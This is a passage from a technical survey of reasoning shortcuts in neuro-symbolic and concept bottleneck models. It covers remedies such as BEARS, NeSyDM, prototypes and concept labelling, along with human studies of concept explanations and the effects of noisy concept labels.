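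BEARS avoids the problem even though each of its extractors treats the concepts as independent. If one extractor assigns all its probability to (1,0) and another to (0,1), their average is the desired distribution. The average must be taken over whole combinations of concepts. In MNIST-Half, the three readings of an image with a 2 and a 3 are (2,3), (3,2) and (4,1), which all add up to 5. Averaging the readings of each digit separately and then combining them as independent values would give the right sum only one time in three.

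### Revealing concepts one after another with NeSyDM

NeSyDM, which van Krieken and colleagues published in 2026, gets the same kind of uncertainty from a single extractor. It uses a masked diffusion model, a network that fills in hidden values over several steps. All concepts start hidden. At each step, the network predicts the hidden concepts from the image and any values already revealed, and the procedure samples from these predictions to reveal some of the concepts. This repeats until none are hidden.

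For the XOR image, the first bit might come out as 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the network then gives the second bit the opposite value. The only possible results are (1,0) and (0,1), each with probability one half. Repeating the procedure many times and counting the results would show the developer that both bits are in doubt.

Each step treats the concepts it reveals as independent, so NeSyDM can reuse existing inference methods that depend on this assumption. The dependence between concepts comes from the order of the steps. If the procedure revealed both XOR bits at once, each combination of bits would again have a probability of 0.25. Using fewer steps therefore saves time but risks producing impossible combinations.

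One part of the training loss trains the network to recover hidden concepts, another trains it to recover hidden labels, and a third favors high entropy among the concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that NeSyDM matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on data unlike the training set, without requiring a choice of ensemble size. They also warn that both methods can require a lot of computation.

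Neither method is designed to find leakage or wrong evidence, since extractors with either fault can still agree on whether each concept is present.

### Which test finds which fault

In the table, a swap exchanges concepts without losing information, and a collapse merges them. The rows on rounding and image edits cover the tests for leakage and wrong evidence from "Concepts that pass an accuracy test but carry the wrong information".

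| Test | What it requires | Swap | Collapse | Leakage | Wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with countrss | Rule, concept list, combinations in the data | Yes, as a possibility | Merged values of one concept, but not merged concepts | No | No |
| One-to-one certification | Rule, concept list, intended assignment | Yes, as a possibility | No | No | No |
| Concept accuracy or F1 | Concept labels | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the images separate the cue from the concept |
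| Joint confusion matrix | Concept labels | Yes, and shows which | Yes, and shows which | No | Only if the images separate them |
| Collapse measure | The true concept values that occur | No | Yes, unless stray predictions hide it | No | No |
| Second rule | New rule and task labels | If the new rule distinguishes the concepts | If the new rule distinguishes them | No | Only if the images separate them |
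| Disagreement, BEARS | Several extractors, shared concept names | If the extractors differ | If the extractors differ | No | Only if the extractors use different cues and the images separate them |
| NeSyDM | Rule, special training | If the model spreads its probability | If the model spreads its probability | No | No |
| Rounding the scores | Task labels | No | No | Yes, except leakage through label-dependent errors | No |
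| Editing irrelevant parts of an image | Marked image regions | No | No | No | Yes |

The first two tests find faults that training could produce, so they cannot show whether a particular model has those faults unless the count is zero. Most of the other tests examine an existing model. A developer with a known rule and a few concept labels could detect swaps and collapse fairly well by combining a count with a confusion matrix, but would still need the last two tests to detect leakage and wrong evidence.

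### Tasks with neither concept labels nor a known rule

No established test covers a real task that has neither concept labels nor a known rule. For example, a hospital might train a part-prototype network on scans labeled only with the final diagnosis. It would then have no rule for which to count shortcuts, no annotations to compare the prototypes with, and no shared concept names for comparing two networks. Concept labels are scarce because their cost grows with the number of concepts, as Skirzyński and colleagues point out, and a complete rule for reading a scan may not exist.

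Artificial data provide both labels and rules, but they don't reliably show whether a model trained on real data has learned the right concepts. A network trained on rendered traffic scenes is a different model from one trained on real photographs. If a developer tests the model trained on photographs with rendered scenes, the model may fail because the images look unfamiliar, even if its concepts are correct on real photographs.

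Checking whether networks agree is the most obvious first test, since it needs no annotation. Researchers would have to match units between networks without mistaking a harmless change of order or sign for an error. They would also need networks with different biases, which nobody can verify from the networks' outputs alone.

Image-editing tests don't need a rule either. If removing a pedestrian from a frame switches off the "red light" unit, the unit's grounding is wrong. But as in the locality tests, a person or a segmentation model has to find the pedestrian first.

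## How much concept labelling is needed and what can replace it

The most direct way to correct a wrong concept is to collect concept labels for some training examples and add a penalty to the training loss whenever the extractor's values differ from them. If a labelled frame showed a pedestrian crossing at a green light, the penalty would apply when the faulty car reported a red light. Concept labels are expensive because someone has to judge every concept in each chosen image. Even if annotators never made a mistake, a task might need no labels or millions, depending on the rule, the data and the network.

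### Why the worst case requires every combination

In the driving rule with three concepts, one combination means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". A flexible network that sees the whole frame can treat each combination as a separate case, so a concept label for one need not affect the others. Marconato and colleagues point out that such a network might fit every labelled combination and still get the unlabelled ones wrong.

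The counting formula gives 7⁷ = 823,543 maps that preserve the task labels when there are no concept labels. Labelling one "stop" combination fixes where the map sends it, which divides the number of maps by seven. Labelling six of the seven "stop" combinations leaves seven maps, six of which are shortcuts. If the unlabelled combination is a pedestrian at a green light, three of those six shortcuts map it to a combination with no pedestrian, the error that made the ambulance dangerous.

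In general, an unrestricted network needs a label for every combination of concepts that has the same task label as another combination. For sums of two digits, that means 98 of the 100 pairs, because only 0 + 0 and 9 + 9 have unique sums. For the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA, it could mean most of the two million combinations. Real networks usually need fewer labels, because a network that has learned to recognise pedestrians in many scenes will often recognise them in a new one. But developers can't tell from the theory when they can rely on that.

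Processing objects separately means fewer labels are needed, because each label then applies to every combination that contains the same object. With one classifier for all digits, ten labels (one per digit) replace the 98 pairs. For the XOR of two bits, the only shortcut left after separate processing flips both bits, so a label for one bit is enough. If each of the 21 driving concepts had its own part of the image, a developer would need examples of 42 concept values (each concept present and absent) instead of two million combinations. In practice, an object detector would have to find those parts first, and its mistakes would add noise. Separate processing also can't separate two properties of one object, such as the colour and shape of a square.

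Concept labels are not sufficient if the model also learns its aggregator. Suppose a model has learned from concept labels to output 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, and the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain no pair with an even first digit and an odd second one. An aggregator that subtracts the second value from the first is correct for all the other pairs, but for the missing pairs it gives −1 instead of 1. Marconato and colleagues warn that models of this kind can learn perfect concepts and still learn a wrong aggregator.

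### Choosing which concepts to label

Some labels are much more useful than others. In the even-and-odd digit data described earlier, the sums link the even digits in a chain: 0 + 6 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12 and 8 + 2 = 10. If one classifier reads all the digits, knowing any one of these five determines the other four. The odd digits form a second chain. Labels for one even and one odd digit therefore exclude all 35 shortcuts, whereas labels for two even digits leave the odd ones undetermined.

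A developer can rarely work out by hand what to label. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposed using the model's uncertainty to decide. The developer computes the entropy of the predicted concepts for each unlabelled example and asks an annotator to label the concepts in the examples with the highest entropy. This standard technique, called active learning, fails if the model is confident about its wrong concepts. BEARS is meant to correct that overconfidence by combining extractors that disagree.

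The experiment used a version of Kandinsky patterns, which are generated images of simple coloured shapes. Each example had three images of three objects, and each object had one of three colours and one of three shapes. The model had to decide whether the third image followed the same pattern as the first two. The researchers first trained DeepProbLog with concept labels for ten red squares and then let it request labels for more objects. With BEARS, concept accuracy rose above 90% after 50 requests. When ordinary DeepProbLog chose the objects by its own uncertainty, concept accuracy levelled off at about 75%, no better than with random choice. Label accuracy was high throughout and did not reflect this difference in concept accuracy.

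The advantage of BEARS may depend on how the model uses its labels. If the nine kinds of object are equally common, 50 random requests have about a 97% chance of including every kind at least once. The random strategy therefore probably didn't miss a colour or shape, yet the model still didn't learn them all. Later experiments on a related task, described below, reached similar accuracy with nine labelled examples. BEARS needs fewer labels but more computing time, because it has to train several extractors.

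Models learn some concepts better than others from the task labels, which also affects where concept labels are useful. Marconato and colleagues describe work by Tsamoura and colleagues (2025) on a task whose label is the larger of two digits. A label of 0 means that both digits are 0, while a label of 9 leaves 19 possible pairs. If all labels are equally common in the data, 0 is the easiest digit to learn. If all digits are equally common, only 1% of the examples have the label 0 and 19% have the label 9, and 9 becomes easier. In the second case, digit counts wouldn't help a developer choose which digits to label, because the difference in difficulty comes from the task's rule.

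### Two sums with sixty readings

The smallest useful test of a substitute for concept labels is the earlier training set of two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If a single classifier reads each digit separately, 60 ways of assigning values to the four digits fit both sums, including one that wrongly reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

Suppose the developer also supplies the products, 4 × 5 = 20 and 3 × 2 = 6. Two numbers with the sum 9 and the product 20 must be 4 and 5, and two with the sum 5 and the product 6 must be 3 and 2. Their order is still undetermined, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on it. If the model swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, it reads the first pair as 5 and 4 and the second as 2 and 3, so all four labels are correct even though every digit is wrong. The model can make each swap independently, so four readings remain, whereas Marconato and colleagues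 conclude that only the correct one does.

Adding a task that depends on the order of the digits rules out these swaps. If the extra label records whether the first digit is larger than the second, the answer is "no" for 4 and 5 and "yes" for 3 and 2, and either swap would reverse one of these answers. On its own, the comparison constrains the model less than the products do. It still allows the model to read 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, and 3 and 2 as 4 and 1.

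| Added to the two sums | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| A guarantee that different digits get different values | 36 |
| "Is the first digit larger?" | 15 |
| Products | 4 |
| Products and "Is the first digit larger?" | 1 |
| Two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |
| Concept labels for the digits 4 and 3 | 1 |

These counts assume a model that fits every label perfectly. Reducing the number of readings does not always reduce the number of concept labels needed. The products cut the number of readings from 60 to 4, but a developer using concept labels to choose among those 4 would still need one for each pair, the same as without the products.

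### Extra rules and extra tasks

Adding a rule helps if the wrong concepts break it. Marconato and colleagues suggest giving the driving model the rule that a red and a green light cannot occur together. A model that swaps red lights and pedestrians would break this rule in a scene with a pedestrian at a green light, because it would report a red and a green light at once. The rule only helps if the training data include such scenes.

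The additional rule is much less effective against a network that takes the whole frame as input. That network can satisfy both rules by labelling the pedestrian at a green light as "red light only", which removes the green light as well. If the data contain every combination except those with both lights, the original rule permits 7⁵ = 16,807 label-preserving maps over the scenes that occur, and the additional rule lowers this to 5⁵ = 3,125. The additional rule would also be false at a junction where two sets of lights are in view. For some tasks, such as adding digits, no rule can be added, because a developer can't change the rules of addition to make the digits easier to learn.

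Adding tasks can reduce the number of shortcuts without changing the original rule. Training one extractor on several tasks has the same effect as training it on a single task that combines all their rules. The ambulance's emergency rule, which exposed the faulty car, could be one of these tasks. With only "red light" and "pedestrian" as concepts, the ordinary stopping rule permits 26 shortcuts. If each training scene also has a label for what an ambulance should do in an emergency, the only combinations that share both labels are "pedestrian" and "pedestrian and red light". This leaves 2² = 4 maps, three of them shortcuts. In all four, the pedestrian unit is correct in every scene, so the red-light unit can be wrong only in scenes with a pedestrian.

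Such tasks are hard to find without already knowing what is wrong. As the digit example shows, a task can easily seem informative and still preserve a swap. Marconato and colleagues consider generating candidate rules automatically and using countrss to see how many shortcuts each one removes. However, the count requires the true concept combinations in the training data, which are usually unavailable, and repeating it for many candidates would take a lot of computation. A developer could instead add a candidate task and see whether an ensemble's extractors disagree less. But the developer would have to collect the new task labels before knowing whether they help, and the extractors might all agree on the wrong concepts.

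Counting shortcuts is also a poor way to choose between tasks if some errors are much worse than others. The emergency rule is valuable because it protects the pedestrian concept from confusion, even though three shortcuts remain. Marconato and colleagues list prioritizing the worst confusions as an open problem. They expect the statistical theory to be a better basis for this than the counts, because it can weight each error differently.

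### Anchoring concepts with a few labelled examples

Between full labelling and none, a developer can label a handful of examples and use them as fixed points. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, combined neuro-symbolic predictors with prototypes of this kind. Unlike those in a part-prototype network, these prototypes have names from the start. The extractor turns an image into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and the prototype m_c of a concept value c is the average embedding of its labelled examples. The probability of c depends on how close the image is to each prototype:

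p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²).

If the only candidates are "4" and "9", and the squared distances to their prototypes are 1 and 3 respectively, the probability of "4" is about 0.88.

The distances also change how the model learns from the rule. In an ordinary network, a violated rule can push an image towards any concept value that would satisfy it, regardless of how much the image resembles other examples of that value. With prototypes, the push towards each value is multiplied by the probability the model already gives it. Andolfi and Giunchiglia illustrate this with a picture of a dog and a rule that links each animal to a class such as mammal or fish. The rule's influence was about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark", compared with roughly 1.0 for each in an ordinary network. The same weighting could slow a necessary correction if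 an image starts close to the wrong prototype.

They also prove that one labelled example per concept value can reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts as much as labelling every occurrence. The proof assumes that all images with the same concept value are closest to the same prototype, even if it is the wrong one, so a single label identifies the whole group.

The main test used the even-and-odd digits. The table gives concept F1 scores out of 100 for three predictors:

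| Method | Digits with concept labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | None | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy | None | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Partial labels | Every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Entropy and partial labels | Every 4 and 9 | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| Reconstruction, entropy and partial labels | Every 4 and 9 | 98 | 35 | 95 |
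| Pretraining on labelled images and over 150 altered copies | One image per digit | 55 | 42 | 39 |
| Prototypes | One image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

The most surprising row is the one for partial labels, which cover one even and one odd digit. By the chain argument, these should determine all ten digits. But the argument assumes a single classifier for all digits and a perfect fit to the sums and concept labels, conditions the trained models may not have met. Adding the entropy term, which discourages a model from using only a few digits, solved the problem for two of the three predictors. So labels that are enough to identify the concepts in theory may still be too few for a model to learn them in training.

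Prototypes worked for all three predictors with ten labelled images. Pretraining an ordinary network on the same images and altered copies was much less effective, and its results varied widely between runs, so the difference was only partly due to the number of labels. On a Kandinsky task with nine labelled examples, the two approaches performed almost equally, with concept accuracies of 90% to 94%. Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute this to how similar the examples of each concept look in that dataset.

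The benefit of prototypes shrinks quickly when labelled examples are missing. If a concept value has no labelled example, the method places its prototype at random around the average of the known ones. On the Kandinsky task, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 94 to 65 with one value unlabelled and to 42 with two, compared with 25 for the version without prototypes. The method also needs at least two labelled values in each set of alternatives, such as two of the three colours.

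### Objectives that use no concept labels

Some remedies take less work because they change the training objective instead of requiring concept labels. Reconstruction adds a decoder, a second network trained to redraw the input from the concept values. If the extractor reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the decoder has no information about which digit to draw. Perfect reconstruction would therefore exclude readings that merge digits, which removes 24 of the 60 readings in the two-sum example. It wouldn't exclude the reading at the start of that example, because a decoder can learn to draw a 2 whenever it receives the value 4.

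In the even-and-odd experiment, reconstruction didn't prevent merging. All three predictors had a collapse of 0.70, which is consistent with using only three of the ten digits. The theoretical benefit depends on the decoder learning to redraw the digits, and the additional loss makes training harder. Road scenes are even harder to reconstruct, because a few concept values don't contain enough information to redraw a street. The decoder would also need the outlines of pedestrians and other objects, which are another form of annotation.

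Contrastive training addresses the same fault without a decoder. It creates altered copies of an image, for example by shifting it slightly, and trains the extractor to give all copies the same concepts and different images different ones. This also discourages merging but not swaps. The alterations must preserve the concept, which rules out turning a 6 upside down, since that makes it a 9. The method can also train the extractor away from correct concepts, because it usually treats all other images in a training batch as different, even if they show the same digit.

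Maximising entropy encourages the model to use all concept combinations about equally often across a batch of images. This is easy to implement, but the complete swap of even and odd digits also uses all ten digits, so the entropy term doesn't penalise it. On real data, the term may favour the wrong frequencies. If 2% of frames contain a pedestrian, an extractor that predicts one in half of all frames has higher entropy than a correct one.

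Smoothing keeps the extractor from being fully certain of any concept combination. This excludes a shortcut that always reports "red light only", but permits one that splits its probability equally between "red light only" and "pedestrian only". Both mean "stop", so the label is still correct. A strong smoothing penalty also works against concept labels, which train the extractor to be certain of the right answer. For predictors with independent concepts, the penalty may reduce label accuracy too, because spreading the probability can put some of it on combinations that give the wrong label.

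Abductive learning starts from the task label, finds the concept combinations that would explain it, selects one, and trains the extractor to predict that combination. Marconato and colleagues cite a proof that this reduces the risk of shortcuts if the selection treats all valid combinations as equally close to the model's current prediction. The procedure can still select the wrong combination, because a label such as "stop" gives it no evidence for choosing a pedestrian over a red light.

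Preventing merged concepts is useful even if some concepts are still swapped, because a few labels can then correct the names. In the even-and-odd task, only the complete swap and the correct reading keep all ten digits distinct. A single labelled digit would show which of the two the model had learned, and if it was the swap, renaming would correct all ten. But the table's results for reconstruction and entropy suggest that attempts to prevent merging often fail.

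### What these remedies achieve on driving data

The results on real road scenes are much weaker. For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 images, for a total of 2,646 yes-or-no labels. Prototypes lowered DeepProbLog's collapse from 0.82 to 0.35, so the model distinguished many more concept combinations. The model's concept F1 rose only from 8 to 16 out of 100, with reported spreads of 13 and 15 points. Pretraining on the same labelled images gave an F1 of 5 and a collapse of 0.85, slightly worse than using no remedy.

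The experiment also varied the number of frames that had action labels but no concept labels. With the same 126 concept-labelled images, an ordinary network's concepts got worse as more of these frames were added, whereas the version with prototypes stayed stable. This is a practical problem for partial labelling, because action labels are easy to collect in large numbers and, in an ordinary network, can outweigh a fixed number of concept labels.

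Marconato and colleagues list four strategies with results on BDD-OIA: concept labels, prototypes, abductive learning and entropy. None prevented all shortcuts. Part of the difficulty is recognising the concepts, which was hard even for the extractor trained directly on concept labels in 2023. Prototypes also depend on images with the same concept having similar embeddings, which may not hold for a concept like a distant red light that takes up very little of the frame.

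The 2024 experiments used uncertainty to choose what to label, but only on coloured shapes. On BDD-OIA, BEARS lowered DeepProbLog's average calibration error for concepts from 0.84 to 0.58. The uncertainty estimates were still far from reliable, so it isn't clear that they would help find useful frames to label.

### Concept labels from pretrained models

A vision-language model could provide the missing labels at almost no cost. The developer can ask it whether each concept is present in an image, or use its similarity scores between the image and the concept names. These labels may be good, because a model probably has to distinguish basic properties such as colour and shape to match huge numbers of images with their captions. Marconato and colleagues suggest that pretraining may therefore act like a mixture of concept labels and extra tasks.

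Debole and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, and Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that pretrained models can fail to identify some basic visual concepts. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but whether those mistakes are consistent also matters. Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out over many images, whereas a model trained on labels that consistently call brake lights "red light" will learn that error.

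Accuracy on the final task can't show whether such labels are good. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained concept bottleneck models on 100 classes of everyday images and replaced the concept names with terms from Roman law or random strings of letters. Models with only linear layers still classified more than 85% of the images correctly, for the same mathematical reason as the random projections discussed earlier.

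Tapli and colleagues then inserted a non-linear step into the extractor, so that the two layers could no longer combine into a single linear classifier. With relevant concepts, this model reached 85.5%, helped by a second training signal from an ordinary classifier. With random strings, accuracy fell by roughly 25 points, which shows that the model now depended on the choice of concepts. It was still right about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 1%. The similarity scores for random strings evidently retain much of the information in an image, and the non-linear step doesn't remove it.

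The same work proposes a way to reject unsuitable concepts before training. It takes each image's 100 highest-scoring concepts, converts their scores into probabilities and computes the entropy. Low entropy means a few concepts stand out, and the maximum is about 4.61. On the everyday images, the average was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much smaller on bird photographs, where the average was 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. This measure can detect an irrelevant list but not a wrong label, because a model that confidently reports "red light" for every brake light would have low entropy.

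Newer image encoders raise task accuracy, but that doesn't show whether the concepts are correct. When Tapli and colleagues replaced ResNet, an older network, with Perception Encoder, a vision model from 2025, their best accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 90.1% to 96.1%. An ordinary linear classifier on the same two encoders improved from 91.3% to 96.6%, so the gain is little evidence that the concepts improved. Testing that would require comparing the predicted concept values with correct ones for each image.

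Language models can also invent both the concepts and the rule, when a developer asks for a list of symbols for a task and a program that computes the answer from them. Stein and colleagues (2025) found that such models may produce poorly grounded symbols that still lead to accurate answers, a failure called symbol hallucination. For example, a model asked to add the digits in an image of 4 and 5 could list them as 3 and 6 and write a program that adds them. The program would still return the correct sum, 9.

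This resembles a reasoning shortcut but is harder to analyse. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the fixed rule determines which wrong concepts preserve the label, so these can be counted. A language model can change its symbols and its program from one prompt to the next, so there is no fixed rule to base the count on. Marconato and colleagues consider it an open question whether pretrained models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and expect that the theory would need to be extended to cover them.

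### Checking machine-made labels at scale

The rule can expose some bad machine labels without extra concept labelling. If the correct action is "go", the three-concept driving rule permits only one of the eight combinations, so any other set of machine labels for that frame must be wrong. If the correct action is "stop", the rule permits seven of the eight. The check can't detect errors that leave the action unchanged, such as labelling a red light instead of a pedestrian.

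Checking a random sample finds common errors but easily misses rare ones. Suppose a model mislabels pedestrians only in one kind of night-time scene, which makes up one frame in 1,000. A sample of 100 frames has about a 10% chance of including such a scene. To raise the chance to 95%, annotators would have to check about 3,000 frames, which means 63,000 yes-or-no labels for 21 concepts. That is more than 20 times the labelling effort of the prototype experiment. Even then, the sample might include only one such scene, and annotators might take the error for an isolated mistake.

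Average accuracy per concept also overstates how many frames are labelled entirely correctly. If a machine labels each of the 21 concepts correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, only 34% of the frames have no wrong label. Annotators could concentrate on frames where a second vision-language model gives different labels. This would work well for errors that only one of the models makes, but models trained on similar images and captions may make some of the same errors. Estimating how many they share requires a set of correct labels that also covers the rare scenes.

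## What people can judge about a learned concept

People supply the concept labels and decide whether a learned concept is wrong. They may misunderstand what a unit responds to, overlook a concept in an image, or disagree about what a concept's name covers, but most of the methods described so far treat their answers as always correct.

A developer usually shows people a concept through its name, the examples that activate it most, or a heat map of the pixels that influenced it, and each of these can mislead them.

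### Names that depend on the list

In a concept bottleneck model, the designer names each unit before training, but the extractor may learn something else, as the faulty "red light" unit did. Other methods name a network's units after training. One is Network Dissection, described in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024). It runs images with outlined and named objects through the network and marks the regions where a unit is most active. It then compares these regions with the outlines of each kind of object. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover together, and a unit whose score passes a threshold gets that object's name.

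The name therefore depends on which objects someone has outlined. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) named 123 units of a scene-recognition network twice, using a different image collection each time. The two names were very different for 60 units. One unit was named "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. Its score for "horse" was 0.171, so the overlap with horses was only about 17% of the combined area. A unit whose real trigger was not outlined can still get a name if an outlined object matches well enough.

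A method can also attribute the effect of one concept to another that is correlated with it. Gupta and Narayanan describe a network that learned to tell vertical lines from horizontal ones in images where the vertical lines were red and the horizontal ones green. A popular method called TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal space for each concept and measures how strongly the prediction depends on that direction. TCAV gave colour a high score, although the network had learned orientation. The proposed remedy is to generate images that differ in only one concept and compare the predictions.

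### What the yellow square leaves open

Bontempelli and colleagues' yellow square shows the same ambiguity for examples. Suppose a part-prototype network has a unit whose strongest examples are all yellow squares. At least four kinds of unit could produce them:

| Object | Colour unit | Shape unit | Unit for the combination | Unit that adds 0.7 for yellow and 0.3 for square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
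| Yellow square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Yellow circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

If the data contain only yellow squares and blue circles, all four units respond identically to every image. If the data also contain yellow circles and blue squares, the yellow circles will appear among the colour unit's strongest examples and the blue squares among the shape unit's. The combination unit and the adding unit will still look the same, because both respond most to yellow squares. A person would also have to see examples with medium and low activations to tell them apart.

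A heat map doesn't help here because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, so it would highlight the square for all four units. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest explaining an activation in terms of features such as colour, shape and texture instead of pixels. A developer could also create the missing objects and see how the unit responds. This is easy with drawn shapes, but in photographs the unit may respond to traces of the editing, as in the locality tests.

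Bontempelli and colleagues point out that someone can judge whether a concept is good enough for a task without fully understanding it, but needs to know its full meaning to judge its weight. For example, nobody can say how much a "warning sign" class should rely on the yellow-square unit without knowing whether the unit detects the colour or the shape.

### How many concepts people can check

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how well people recognise concepts whose names they understand. They showed ten photographs of scenes to 125 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three groups, given lists of 8, 16 and 32 named concepts respectively, marked which concepts were present in each photograph. Their marks determined a score for each of four scene classes, and participants had to work out which class a model had predicted. A fourth group saw example images of each class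 instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Share of the concepts present that participants recognised | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | not measured | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often participants' marks gave the highest score to the class the model predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The concepts had little or no advantage over example images, and results varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

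When asked how many concepts an explanation should have, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32, whereas the standard bird model has 112 concepts. The limit reflects people's preferences more than their accuracy, because even with eight concepts, participants missed more than a quarter of those present. They were not looking for a model's mistakes, but missing a concept would matter there too, because a person who overlooks a lamp in a photograph cannot notice that the model also failed to detect it.

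### Whether concept explanations make people trust a model too much

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 12 doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck model. The model was right on 70% of these images. Participants could change its concept values and see how its diagnosis changed. They agreed with the model's first diagnosis 82% of the time when they left the concepts unchanged, but only 66% of the time when they changed any.

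Furby and colleagues conclude that participants who changed nothing seemed to trust the model too much, since they agreed with it more often than it was right. This is weak evidence of too much trust. With two possible diagnoses and participants who were right 78% of the time, they would have agreed with the model on about 61% of the images even if their mistakes had been unrelated to its mistakes. Their higher agreement might mean that the model influenced them, or that the same images were hard for both. Participants may also have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. A group that worked without the model would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study did not include one.

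Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. Those who saw the model's concepts agreed with its advice more often and played more accurately than those who saw only the advice. Changing the concepts was associated with further agreement but no significant gain in accuracy.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments that did include unaided participants. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species was in a photograph. Everyone judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The model used only six concepts, to keep the explanations manageable.

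| Help from the model | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

Participants' overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three kinds of help in either experiment. Accuracy on items the model got wrong is a better measure of excessive trust. For emails, participants who saw fixed concepts were right on 68% of these items, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label, so seeing the concepts apparently helped them resist the model's errors. The bird experiment found no significant difference of this kind.

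Overall trust ratings did not differ between the groups that received help. However, participants who had changed at least one concept rated the model lower than the label-only group did on one question, whether it could do the task better than a novice. They may have noticed concept errors, or people who were more sceptical to begin with may have been more likely to change a concept. Neither set of studies shows that concept explanations generally make people trust a model too much.

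### Where errors in concept labels come from

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) examined how people label concepts when they can express doubt. Each of 89 participants described two bird photographs using 28 groups of concepts, such as beak shape and wing colour. For each group, participants selected the plausible values and gave each a probability, which produced 4,984 judgements.

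Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, but some were very poorly so. On average, participants gave too little probability to unlikely values and too much to likely ones, and their most common answers were 0 and 100%. They seldom chose "buff", a pale yellowish brown, even when it was appropriate. Some were confident about the shape of a hidden wing. Collins and colleagues compared these answers with the average labels for each species, which they do not regard as definitive. Some apparent errors may therefore be accurate descriptions of an unusual photograph.

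The original labels for this dataset record annotators' certainty only as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". An annotator who marked a beak as "probably" dagger-shaped might have meant 70% dagger-shaped and 30% pointed, or might have been unsure about every shape on the list. Developers have to choose how to convert these labels into probabilities, and Collins and colleagues found that this choice could substantially change a model's accuracy after people corrected its concepts.

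The usual bird labels come from a vote within each species, which reduces noise but gives every image of the species the same attributes. This works well if every bird of the species has the attribute and it is always visible. But suppose 10 of 30 photographs show the bird from behind, and annotators correctly report that they see no stripes on its chest. The vote still labels all 30 photographs "striped chest", replacing 10 accurate descriptions with a claim about something the image doesn't show. An extractor can fit those 10 labels only by using other signs of the species, as Saralajew and colleagues' model did. Bogani and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checking the labels by hand.

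Training can also make a correct label wrong. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* that developers routinely crop training images at random. A crop may remove a bird's tail while the label still describes it.

### What wrong labels do to a model

To measure the damage, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped concept labels at random in the bird dataset and in a collection of animal photographs called AwA2. They then trained models on the altered labels:

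| Share of concept labels flipped | Concept accuracy, birds | Task accuracy, birds | Concept accuracy, animals | Task accuracy, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74% | 78.5% | 86% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50% | 78.1% | 82% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4% | 75.3% | 42% |

Each bird image has 112 concepts, so the fall in concept accuracy from 96.5% to 85.4% raises the number of wrong concepts per image from about four to about 16. Flipping the species labels as well did little further harm.

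The errors were concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With 40% of the labels flipped, these concepts had an average accuracy of about 40%, compared with almost 99% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all in this less accurate group.

Park and colleagues suggest that rare concepts suffer because random label flips make all concepts look about equally common. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of images and annotators get 20% of its labels wrong. They will mark it as present in 23% of images, but only about one in six of those will contain it. If the concept were present in half of all images, four out of five images marked "present" would contain it.

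### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

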